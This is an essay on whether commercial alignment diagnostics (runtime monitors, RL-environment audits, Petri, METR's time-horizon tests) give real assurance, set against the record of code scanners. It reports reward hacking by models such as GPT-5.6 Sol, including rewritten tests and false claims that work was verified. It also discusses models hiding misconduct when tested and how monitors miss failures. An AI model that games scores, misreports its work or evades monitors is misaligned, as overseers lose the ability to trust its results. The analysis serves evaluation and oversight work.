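# Can a Commercial Market for Alignment Diagnostics Deliver Real Assurance?

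## What is sold as an alignment diagnostic, and what would count as assurance?

An alignment diagnostic is a tool or service for checking for signs that an AI system is pursuing something other than what its makers intend, such as deceiving the user, switching off oversight, or getting a good score on a task without doing it. By late 2026, start-ups, data vendors, AI developers, non-profits and government institutes all supplied diagnostics. Many customers are companies that run AI agents, which are models that take actions, such as editing files and sending messages, as well as answer questions. These products may or may not provide assurance, which means justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can check.

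### The GPT-5.4 evaluation

In April 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published a "time horizon" for OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects over a hundred software tasks and pays skilled people to do most of them to measure how long they take. It then runs the AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent runs.

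OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports a first estimate of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. The estimate dropped to about 6 hours after human reviewers looked at how the model had succeeded and threw out some of the successes.

The discarded successes were reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task. The flaw is often in the grader, the program (or second AI model) that decides whether an attempt succeeded. NIST, the US standards agency, lists cases that evaluators have caught, such as models that rewrote the test code and agents that searched a project's later history for information about the bug they had to fix. The same flaws do more lasting damage in an RL environment, a simulated task with an automatic grader on which developers train a model by reinforcement learning.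 Because this training reinforces whatever scores well, the model learns the hacks that raise its score.

METR's search for hacks is itself an alignment diagnostic, and a fairly laborious one. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several reviewers decide each flagged case. The time horizon comes out too low if the reviewers reject an honest success (a false alarm) and too high if a hack gets past them (a missed flaw).

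Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 50 hacks, and reviewers flag 60 runs, of which 40 are hacks. Precision is 40/60, or 67%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. Anyone can calculate precision by rechecking the 60 flagged runs, but calculating recall requires knowing about the 10 hacks among the 940 unflagged runs. A supplier can therefore usually report its false alarms accurately, but has much more trouble reporting the flaws it missed.

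The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Two months after GPT-5.4, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same standard setup. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

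### Tools, results and verdicts

People use the word "diagnostic" for three different products, and it's easy to pay for one and believe you own another.

A *tool* helps its user find faults. METR's keyword search is a tool because it flags runs that a person then inspects.

A *test result* compares systems. Examples include a time horizon and a table of deception scores for several models. According to OpenAI's playbook, evaluators should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to make the comparison fair. They also have to treat hacks the same way for every model because, as NIST points out, a loophole in a task penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour figure about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Under the more generous count, GPT-5.6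 Sol would have scored well above both.

A *verdict* is a judgement that a third party relies on without redoing the work. The third party might be a hospital buying an AI system, an insurer pricing it, or a regulator. OpenAI's playbook makes nearly the same distinction when it separates an evaluation (one test) from an assessment (a broader judgement on whether the evidence supports a claim, which may also draw on documents and interviews). The playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which are the claims that matter most here.

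In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR did not stand by its own measurement but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions. But because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight on which the public could rely.

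Now, why can a good tool be worthless as a verdict? Take a tool that catches a certain dangerous habit in 40% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. An engineer should be delighted with it, since every report is a real fault that she can go and fix. Now give the same tool to an insurer who thinks it as likely as not that a given model has the habit. The tool finds nothing. The chance that the model has the habit anyway is

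(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

The clean report lowers the insurer's estimate of the risk only from 50% to 37.5%, which is too little to justify writing a policy. With a recall of 95%, the same calculation gives about 5%. Running the weaker tool ten times doesn't help if it misses the same models every time.

A clean report is even weaker evidence when the engineer has already used the tool to fix the model. Suppose she runs the tool, fixes everything it reports, and runs it again. The second report is clean more or less by construction, because any remaining faults are ones the tool can't detect. The tool has helped her improve the model, but the insurer sees the second report, which is almost no evidence about the remaining faults.

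At least one toolmaker is open about the limits of its tool. According to its Ecosyste.ms page, *envfuzz* is a small free program that attacks an RL environment with scripted cheats and blocks the environment's publication if any cheat earns reward without doing the task. Its developer calls it a "falsifier" of reward-hackability and "not a prover" of safety.

### Four conditions for assurance

For a diagnostic to support a verdict, four things have to hold:

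1. The tool detects real cases of the misbehaviour, including cases that its makers did not have in mind when they built it.
2. Someone independent of the supplier has shown that it does.
3. The right people use it and act on what it reports.
4. The supplier gains nothing by a false "all clear".

A product can meet any one of these criteria and fail the rest. An accurate detector offers no protection if everyone dismisses its warnings. An assessor with no stake in the result can still miss problems because the detector is weak, and then honestly report that there are none.

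*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a published standard for such verdicts. Its large author list includes staff of METR and of Apollo Research, another assessor. It calls for auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, to interview staff, and to disclose their financial ties. It also calls for conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, since an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

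They grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They say current practice reaches only the lowest level and the upper two are not yet feasible. Several of them work in the business, so they may have had some interest in describing a large gap. Still, METR's caveat about GPT-5.6 Sol, five months after they wrote in January 2026, fits their description rather well.

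### Who sells what in late 2026

The most visible commercial products are runtime monitors, which watch an AI agent while it works. Apollo Research, which also evaluates OpenAI's models, makes one called Watcher. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced it in February as a system that would flag more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception, in agents' logs. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes a later version that can also intervene. It reviews each step a coding agent is about to take, stops the dangerous ones and explains why, and leaves a record that the customer's security team can check later.

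Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* sets out how the blocking works:

- Fixed rules settle the easy cases. Reading a file, for instance, passes automatically. In Apollo's own traffic the rules dispose of 55% of actions.
- A cheap language model screens the rest and errs on the side of suspicion. It passes about 6% of all actions upwards.
- A stronger and more expensive model makes the final call. It scores severity from 1 to 10, where severity means how much control the user loses, or turns out to have lost already, if the action goes ahead. At the default threshold of 6 Watcher blocks the action or refers it to the user.

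In day-to-day traffic Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand.

Apollo Research reports that the default version of Watcher catches 92.9% of high-severity failures (scores of 8 to 10) and blocks no benign actions (1 to 3). These are good results, and Apollo deserves credit for explaining how it got them. It inserted failures of chosen kinds and severities into real coding sessions, producing 1,965 test actions. AI models labelled the severity of each action, and Apollo checked the labelling against a little over 100 steps annotated by a researcher. It also adjusted Watcher's context, models and thresholds to do well on its own evaluations. The figures are therefore evidence that Watcher detects the failures Apollo thought of, but not yet an independent demonstration of its performance. They also leave out the middle of the scale, where judgement is probably hardest.

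They also don't establish precision, the share of blocks that are correct. Watcher has a cheaper "Lite" version, with a recall of 88.4% and a false-alarm rate that Apollo Research puts below 1%. Suppose that one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous. A million actions would then include 100 dangerous ones, and Lite would catch about 88. At a false-alarm rate of a full 1%, it would also block about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. The real rate must be far lower, at least for the default version, or Watcher could not block so few actions in daily use. But a customer can't calculate precision from recall and a false-alarm rate without also knowing how often agents misbehave.

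Watcher is partly an alignment diagnostic. Much of what the live version stops (leaked passwords, deleted databases, unvetted downloads) would interest a security team whatever the cause. But the severity score also counts evidence that the user's intent no longer steers the agent, such as an attempt to turn off logging. Apollo Research thinks most failures today are plain damage to files, but expects loss of steering to become the dominant kind of failure as agents run longer.

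The buyers are companies whose programmers use coding agents. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* announces that the standard product is free and invites teams that want to host it themselves to get in touch. Buying the enterprise edition also starts with a sales call. The monitoring models add 3–5% to the cost of running the agent.

Watcher is one of many such products. White Circle, a Paris start-up, sells software that sits between a business's users and the AI model and checks inputs and outputs against the business's own rules. A promise of a refund that the business doesn't owe would count as a violation. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) lists the coding company Lovable and unnamed financial and legal firms as customers. The founder promotes the company's independence, asking, "Why would you trust Anthropic to judge Anthropic's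 model outputs?" That is a fair point, but the investors Nolan lists include OpenAI's head of developer experience and an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic.

Raindrop, which catches agents failing in live use, raised $35 million in September 2026 (Metinko, 2026, *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents*). It now also looks for failures before a customer releases a change (Dina, 2026, *Raindrop Series A takes it to $50m for agent monitoring*). In November, Pretxt launched another real-time oversight product with $5 million in funding (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*). AI developers also build their own monitors, as OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes.

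Testing kits check AI applications before release by sending them scripted or machine-written prompts and reporting the bad answers. Their users are mostly the programmers who built the applications. Promptfoo, whose owners have sold it, is a well-known example.

Sellers of RL environments are less familiar to the public, but their products are used in training, closer to where misalignment arises. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 such companies in January 2026. They sell mainly to AI developers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and contracts that often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the quality that mattered most.

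Some of these sellers audit what they sell. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, by Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues at the data company Centific, describes running scripted agents on each task before any real model attempts it. One agent does the work properly, one cheats, one does nothing and one acts at random. In a task about checking prices against contracts, the honest agent made 75 calls to the available software, while the cheating agent made none and wrote a paragraph claiming that everything was finished and verified. The grader read only the final answer and gave the cheating agent the higher score. The cheating agent outscored the honest one on 13 of 16 tasks.

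Centific now grades such tasks by the state of the software after the run. In its audits, it has also found the opposite error, which makes a sound model seem incapable. Another team's test program stopped 97 of 100 runs by one model because it treated silent reasoning as inactivity.

These are a vendor's accounts of its own products, published to win customers, so 13 out of 16 should not be read as a rate for the industry. But the incentives are better than this suggests, because the customer trains a model on the environments it buys. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs per task, and a flawed environment could teach the model to cheat, so the developer has a strong reason to check them. A hospital that later buys the trained model has the same interest but no access to the environments.

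AI developers also give tools away. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Petri in October 2025. In Petri, an "auditor" model invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, flattery, help with harmful requests and similar faults. With *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic added 70 scenarios and published results for several companies' models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Petri got a third version and a new owner, the non-profit Meridian Labs, in May 2026. Anthropic said Petri should be independent of any AI developer so that others would see its results as neutral and credible. The transfer addresses who controls the tool, but not how often the judge model is right.

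The last group is non-profit and government evaluators, including METR and NIST. The UK government's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. These evaluators sometimes get access that no ordinary customer has. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version of it, and its raw reasoning text. But they lack capacity. One time-horizon measurement takes METR at least a week or two, and METR warns readers not to treat its list of measurements as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the list still lacked figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

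### Why compare them with code scanners?

Nearly everything in this market is a year or two old, too new to have a track record. The market for code scanners, programs that search software for flaws, is about 25 years old and does have one. The most common kind, a static analyser, checks software without running it. For example, it might detect that a website puts visitors' input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker type in a command of their own. The scanner then reports the line and the type of flaw, and a programmer decides whether the report is right.

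Buyers in both markets are in a similar position. A company pays for an automated search for hidden flaws in something too large to read through, and it can check the flaws reported far more easily than it can find the ones missed. Scanner vendors also sold to people who couldn't tell a good product from a poor one, and those customers were also tempted to treat a clean scan as proof that the software was safe. So the scanner market has already been a real test of something like each of the four conditions.

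The comparison with code scanners is weak because a model may well behave differently when it recognises a test, while source code doesn't change when it is scanned. Finding fewer faults in a model could therefore be a bad sign, which isn't a concern with a code scanner. METR took some comfort from how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was to see, because it meant OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse things too. But METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it.

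## How many real flaws did commercial code scanners find?

Code scanners have been on sale long enough for researchers to test them on programs with known flaws. On real software, the tools have found between almost none and about half of the known flaws. They miss flaws partly because of how they work and partly because of what their makers decided to leave out.

### How a static analyser finds a flaw

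In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey, Block and colleagues describe how they turned an academic bug finder into Coverity, one of the best-known commercial static analysers. One of their examples is the rule that a program must release any lock it takes. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. If one part never releases the lock, the others can wait forever.

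Suppose a function takes a lock, opens a file, writes to it and releases the lock. If the file won't open, the function gives up early, and the programmer forgot to release the lock in that case. A static analyser finds the mistake in roughly four steps:

1. It collects the source code, ideally by watching the build (the process that turns source code into a runnable program), so that it sees exactly the files that go into the product.
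2. It parses the code, which means working out its grammatical structure, and draws a map of which statement can follow which. Here the map forks at the point where the file opens or doesn't.
3. It follows the paths through the map and keeps a note of whatever matters for the rule. For this rule the note is just "lock taken" or "lock free".
4. It compares the note with the rule. On the path where the file won't open, the function ends with the note still at "lock taken", so the tool reports a flaw.

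To find many security flaws, a tool needs a different kind of note, one that records where data came from. In taint analysis, the tool marks any data from outside the program as untrusted and follows it from variable to variable. It reports a flaw if the data reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database command, without being checked. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 analysers from the research literature and found that 169 track the flow of data, as taint analysis does.

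### Why vendors gave up the guarantee

An analyser is *sound* for a given rule if it reports every violation of that rule, so if it reports nothing, the code is guaranteed not to break the rule. Coverity's makers chose to build an unsound analyser, which aimed to find as many errors as possible, with no guarantee of finding them all. That was controversial among researchers around 2000, but according to Bessey and colleagues it had become close to standard in commercial products by 2010.

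They had decent reasons. Every fork in a program can double the number of paths, so a function with 30 independent forks has more than a billion. Customers wanted to scan overnight, which for a million lines of code means about 1,400 lines a minute. Even unlimited time wouldn't be enough, because no algorithm can answer this kind of question correctly for every possible program, so any tool's answer will sometimes be a guess.

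A sound tool has to report a flaw wherever it cannot rule one out, which leads to false alarms. *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi) describes a study at Ericsson that found this trade-off in practice. Polyspace Verifier, a tool that aims at proof, raised many false alarms. Coverity and another commercial tool, Klocwork, seemed to miss some real flaws in order to raise fewer false alarms.

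It made commercial sense to miss flaws rather than raise false alarms, because programmers start ignoring a tool that is often wrong but usually don't notice a missed flaw. When Coverity's engineers had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, they typically chose fewer false alarms. For many years the product left out checks for concurrency errors, such as two parts of a program changing the same data at once, because many users couldn't follow the explanations, not because the errors were hard to find.

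The tool also missed flaws in code it couldn't read. Programmers write in many dialects that their own compiler accepts but a scanner may not, and an unsound tool can skip a file it can't read. In the early research version, a mistake in the handling of arrays (numbered lists of data) made the tool skip most uses of them for more than nine months. Users could not have detected the omission from a clean report.

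Version 2.4 of Coverity reported about 2,400 errors in one customer's code, and the customer's programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then installed version 3.6, which reported 3,600. Some of the new reports were presumably false alarms, but the lack of a report from the older version had clearly been weak evidence that code was free of errors.

### A skilled analyst against two leading tools

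*Manual vs. Automated Vulnerability Assessment* (Kupsch and Miller, 2009) compared Coverity and its rival Fortify with a careful human search. Kupsch and Miller chose these two tools because all the practitioners they asked in industry, government and universities named them as the best automated tools.

The test program was Condor, which distributes computing jobs across networks of machines. In 2005 and 2006, analysts at the University of Wisconsin reviewed it by hand. They mapped its parts, listed what an attacker would want to reach, and worked out which parts trusted which. They then read the code, starting where an attack would do the most damage. Their review and a couple of outside reports yielded 15 serious flaws, each confirmed by a working attack. Kupsch and Miller then ran both tools on the same version of Condor with all their checks switched on.

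Fortify found six of the 15 flaws. Coverity found one, which Fortify had found too.

All six flaws involved functions that programmers already know are dangerous, and a simple text search for the functions' names would have found them. Coverity missed five of the six because of how it did taint analysis. For instance, if a program copied text one character at a time, Coverity no longer treated the copy as coming from outside the program.

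Nine flaws escaped both tools. One was in code that the test machine never compiled, so neither tool analyzed it. The other eight were design flaws. In one, Condor never checked who was requesting a saved job, so an impostor could tamper with other people's work. No line of code was faulty, so a scanner could find this flaw only by detecting that a necessary identity check was missing.

Fortify produced 15,466 reports and Coverity 2,686. Kupsch and Miller had time only to sample them, so they could not calculate precision. They concentrated on the reports most likely to matter for security and found no significant flaw that the human search had missed.

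It's fair to be a bit suspicious of this comparison, because it covers a single program and Kupsch and Miller's own group had developed the manual method. That method had also supplied most of the known flaws, so the tools could hardly have found more. But this doesn't explain Coverity's poor result on the six easy flaws, and the tools couldn't find the eight design flaws for reasons that apply to any program. Other researchers would have trouble repeating the test on today's products, because vendors' licences often forbid publishing the results.

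### Artificial bugs and real ones

Fifteen flaws are too few for statistical analysis. A researcher who wants thousands practically has to create them, as the US National Security Agency did for its Juliet test suite. Each Juliet case is a page or two of code containing one flawed function and at least one sound function that resembles it, so a script can score a scanner's results.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi ran three widely used commercial tools, which they don't name, on 21,265 Juliet cases in C and C++ and 7,516 in Java. They included only kinds of flaw that all three tools were supposed to detect. Even so, no tool caught any case of 6 of the 22 kinds in C and C++ (27%) or 2 of the 19 kinds in Java (11%). These are percentages of *kinds* of vulnerability, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages of vulnerabilities. The three tools' recall was 25%, 32% and 59% for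 C and C++, and 14%, 26% and 3% for Java.

The paper compares recall below 50% to random guessing, which isn't quite right, because random guessing would also flag half of the sound functions. The best tool on C and C++ flagged 59% of the flawed functions and only 7% of the sound ones, far better than chance. The worst flagged 25% of the flawed functions and 35% of the sound ones, which looks worse than chance. But the scoring was uneven, because a hit counted only if the tool named the right kind of flaw or a closely related one, while any security warning on a sound function counted as a false alarm.

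*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) notes that many other tests on artificial bugs report much higher detection rates, around 80% for some of the tools tested. For example, Infer, a free analyser from Meta, caught 79% of the Juliet flaws in four categories. The 25–59% above came from the same suite, which suggests that a tester can change the figure a lot just by choosing the tools and the categories.

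Lipp and colleagues tested five free code scanners and one commercial scanner, whose name they withheld, on 192 real, publicly recorded flaws from 27 open-source programs totaling 1.15 million lines. The commercial scanner did best. It found 53% of the flaws under the most generous scoring, which gave credit for flagging any function involved in the flaw for any reason. It found 20% under the strictest, which required flagging every function involved and naming the right class of flaw. Infer found less than 30% even under the most generous scoring, though the version tested was from 2018.

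The gap arises because real flaws are more complicated than artificial bugs. An artificial bug is usually a small change to a single instruction, with the mistake close to the damage it causes. One of the 192 real flaws begins where a program measures a piece of text and adds one to the length. If the text is extremely long, the result can wrap round to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory, and a copy operation 15 lines later writes past the end of it. None of the six tools flagged the calculation, but three flagged later lines where the damage could appear, which at least points a programmer to the right function.

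Running several tools helps, because they find different things. Bessey and colleagues call it an open secret that even a much better tool rarely catches everything that a worse one does. In Lipp and colleagues' test, the best combination used five tools. It cut the share of missed flaws from 47% to 30% on the generous marking and from 80% to 69% on the strictest. That is a gain of 17 and 11 percentage points, or 34 and 21 flaws. (The paper's summary gives the gain as 21 to 34 percentage points, apparently mixing up the two units.)

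Besides finding extra flaws, the combination flagged another 15% of the 55,203 functions in the programs, or roughly 8,300. A programmer would have to look through about 240 more functions for each extra flaw on the generous marking, and nearly 400 on the strictest. Some of those functions may contain flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

### Have newer tools done better?

Nobody knows how many real flaws most code analysers find, because their makers haven't measured it. Of the 246 papers in Hermann and colleagues' survey, 43 report precision and 39 report recall. The most common evaluation, used in 182 papers, is to run the tool on some programs and discuss what it found. Measuring recall is harder, because lists of known flaws in real software are scarce. The survey also found that 147 papers don't discuss limitations, and that only 11.8% of papers report finding a flaw an attacker could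 exploit. These are academic tools, and vendors may well test their products more thoroughly in private, but that doesn't help buyers who never see the results.

Recent studies have sometimes found very low recall, the share of real flaws that a tool detects. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools, two of them from industry, on 320 real flaws in programs written in the Rust programming language. Rust prevents many memory errors by design, so the flaws that remain tend to be subtle. The best tool, Rudra, found 19 of the 320, and each of the others missed more than 97%. On 25 of the most popular projects in the same collection, more than 80% of the reports from each of four tools were false alarms.

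The 320 flaws belong to 84 kinds, and no tool claims to cover more than 18 of those kinds. A toolmaker could reasonably object to losing marks for flaws its tool wasn't designed to find. But for someone deciding how much to trust a clean report, flaws outside a tool's range matter as much as those inside it.

Scanners built on language models are more promising. The model reads and searches the code to infer where data goes, rather than matching fixed rules. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners of both types on 26 small web applications with 676 known flaws and 120 labelled traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Pellew and Raza disclose that they work for Kolega.Dev, which sells one of the scanners.

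The test ranks scanners by an F score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F = (1 + b²) × P × R / (b² × P + R).

With b = 1 the two count equally (F1). Pellew and Raza prefer b = 3, which weights recall nine times as heavily (F3), because an attacker needs only one missed flaw. Some of their results, with F scores out of 100:

| Scanner | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 | F3 |
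|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised, language model | 81% | 39% | 52 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 50% | 79% | 61 | 52 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General language model | 26% | 93% | 41 | 28 |
| Semgrep | Fixed rules | 18% | 21% | 19 | 18 |
| Snyk | Rules and data flow | 17% | 28% | 21 | 17 |
| SonarQube | Fixed rules | 7% | 61% | 12 | 7 |

Kolega.Dev ranks first on F3 and sixth on F1. The argument for F3 has some merit, but F3 penalizes false alarms only lightly. A scanner that caught every flaw but was wrong in four out of five reports would score 71, far ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company's top ranking therefore depends on its own staff's choice of F3. To their credit, they publish the labels, raw outputs and F1 scores, so anyone can redo the ranking.

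The advantage of language models over fixed rules doesn't depend on that choice. It is biggest for flaws that require understanding what the code does. Language models found 95% of the openings for malicious database commands, against 32% for the rule-based tools. It's unclear how far this carries over to ordinary software, because the 26 applications are teaching examples with deliberate flaws, they total about 20,000 lines, and the models had probably seen some of them in training. The traps guard against a model that flags everything as dangerous, but not against one that has memorized where the flaws are.

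Language models can also miss flaws in new ways. Claude Opus 4.6 finished scanning only 19 of the 26 applications. A specialised agent from GitHub's security team found less than 8% of the flaws, because it picks three to five threats per application and examines those in depth. The same model can also give different answers on different runs, so a run that finds no flaws may be followed by one that does.

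### The case for scanners

Scanners can still be useful. Bessey and colleagues regard it as an empirical law that a reasonable tool will always find serious errors in a large code base that nobody has scanned before. If programmers have to obey a rule hundreds of times, they will break it somewhere. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed Coverity for a total of more than a billion lines of code.

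The best example in their article is a very simple mistake in the X Window System, which draws the windows on many Unix and Linux machines. One line was meant to check whether the program was running with administrator rights, but the programmer had left out a pair of brackets. As a result, the condition could never be true, and any local user could take over the machine. Coverity caught the mistake with a check that one engineer had written as a quick exercise to get to know the scanner.

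Scanners also don't miss repeated flaws through fatigue, as people can. Two of the Condor flaws recurred in nearly identical form, in nine places altogether, and Fortify found all nine. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of finding flaws in one Java application. Static analysis found the most flaws, but testers who attacked the application by hand, following their own ideas, found more severe ones. Each method found flaws that the others missed.

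The tests on real flaws probably underestimate the scanners, too. Researchers build them from public records, which include a flaw only if it survives until release. If a programmer scans her code and fixes the reported flaws before release, nobody records them. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77% used at least one static analyser, so many easily detected flaws could be missing from the records. A scanner's recall on new code may therefore be well above 53%.

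But for a customer who relies on the clean report, only the surviving flaws matter, so the low figures are the relevant ones.

### What a proof covers that a scan does not

In formal verification, an engineer starts with a property the program should have, rather than a list of known mistakes, and states it in a precise logical language. The property might be that the program never writes outside the memory reserved for it, whatever the input. A person or a machine then constructs a mathematical proof that the code has the property, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step.

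In the earlier lock example, a clean scan means that the tool found no path on which the program keeps the lock. A proof shows that none of the billion paths does this, including those followed on inputs that no tester would think to try.

A proof is also better evidence to give to someone else. The recipient can run the checker without trusting whoever wrote the proof, which is close to the definition of assurance. The customer can also see when a verification tool can't handle a piece of code, because it produces no proof, whereas a scanner that can't handle the code may still produce a clean report.

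A proof about source code assumes that the compiler and hardware behave as described, and it covers only the stated property. Even if an engineer proved that Condor never writes outside its memory, an impostor could still tamper with other people's jobs. The engineer would have to state the requirement that only the owner may change a saved job before trying to prove it.

Prusti, one of the six tools in the Rust test, is a verifier. It can prove, for instance, that a calculation never exceeds the largest number the computer can store. It was the most precise of the six, as 17 of its 20 reports were correct, but it missed more than 97% of the 320 flaws. It covers 8 of the 84 kinds of flaw.

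Engineers can write down many of the properties they want ordinary software to have. But nobody has defined "pursues what its makers intend" precisely enough to prove that an AI model does it, so an alignment diagnostic has to work like a scanner, reporting the signs of trouble it recognises.

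## Why did programmers ignore scanner warnings, and when did they act on them?

A scanner makes software safer only if somebody reads its reports and fixes the flaws, and programmers often didn't. Part of the reason was alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after too many have proved false or useless. But programmers also dismissed correct reports because they didn't understand them or because the reports came at a bad time.

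### Coverity and the 30% problem

According to Bessey and colleagues, false alarms easily caused problems when they made up more than 30% of Coverity's reports. Programmers lost trust in the tool and labelled the more complicated real flaws as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20% of reports for its established checks.

People also tended to dismiss the whole tool if the first three or so reports were false. A ridiculous false alarm did extra damage, because an expensive tool needs a supporter inside the company, and that supporter usually has an enemy who would gladly tell others about the mistake.

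Coverity's makers gave up hoping that better technology would get rid of the problem, because programmers also rejected correct reports. In one case, a C program set aside space for four numbers, in positions numbered 0 to 3, and then wrote to position 4, which damages whatever lies next in memory. The programmer insisted that the language standard allowed writing one past the end and, after a heated argument, offered to agree to disagree. Similar confusion came up every few months.

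Coverity left out its concurrency checks to avoid such confusion. Programmers have to redo the tool's reasoning in their heads before they believe it, which is hard when the reasoning is long. They don't have to understand the analysis that removes false alarms, because its only effect is that some reports never appear. So Coverity's filtering became far more sophisticated than the original research tool's, while its detection fell behind in some respects.

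Some programmers understood the report and didn't care. When shown a clear memory error in important code, they shrugged and said that the program would crash and a customer would call.

### When a better version looked worse

The customer whose error count rose to 3,600 after an upgrade was unhappy because the new version seemed to have undone all the work the manager's team had put into fixing errors. The manager also wanted to know how Coverity had missed the extra errors the first time.

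Bessey and colleagues attribute customers' anger at upgrades to the way companies reward managers, who earn bonuses when the graph of errors goes down but not when it jumps up. Some customers never upgraded, and others upgraded and then reverted. Some refused to upgrade before releasing their own software, when new findings would have been most useful. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% with each release of its tool, which ruled out whole classes of better analysis.

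The same could easily happen with alignment diagnostics. If a company measures safety by the number of flagged agent sessions, a better detector will make its AI look less safe. The supplier then has a commercial reason to keep the results steady.

### What programmers complained about

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 programmers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 19 complained that the tools explained their results badly. Seventeen had trouble adapting a tool to their needs, 15 said the tools fitted badly into their work, and 14 complained about the output, including false alarms and too many warnings. Some of them felt false alarms would bother them less if the tools presented results better.

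The sample is small, with 16 professionals at one large company and four graduate students. All had used such tools, so the study doesn't cover people who never tried one.

A later review of 89 papers, *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024), ranks the complaints differently. More than two-thirds of the papers mention false alarms, nearly twice as many as mention poor output, the next most common complaint. But the review counted how many papers mention a problem, not how much harm it does. The two complaints also overlap, because a programmer who can't follow a correct report will often call it a false alarm.

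### What changed at Google and Facebook

Google failed three times to get its programmers to use FindBugs, a free analyser for Java programs. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe the attempts:

- In 2006, Google ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a web page, which few programmers visited.
- In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.
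- FindBugs then posted comments during code review, when a colleague checks a change before it joins the shared code. Google dropped this in 2011, partly because useless reports had cost the tool its credibility.

Google then adopted a stricter definition of a false alarm. A report counts as an "effective false positive" if the programmer takes no action on it, even if the report is correct. This makes toolmakers responsible for badly worded warnings. For example, about once a week a programmer complained that one check had miscounted the values passed to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time, because the programmers were using placeholders that the function didn't accept. The team reworded the warning to name the one placeholder that worked, and the complaints stopped.

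Google's limit on false alarms depends on what a warning interrupts. Google allows no effective false positives from a check that stops a program from being built, but up to 10% from one that comments during code review. Programmers can click "Not useful" on any comment, and if these clicks pass 10% for a check, Google switches it off until its author improves it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, compared with about 250 daily clicks on "Not useful".

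These numbers are good, but they show that programmers liked the reports, not that the checks found the flaws that matter. All the checks that Google used widely were fairly simple. Google said it did not attempt deeper analysis partly because of the work needed to reduce false alarms. Programmers can't click "Not useful" on a flaw that a tool missed, so the rule gives toolmakers no incentive to find more.

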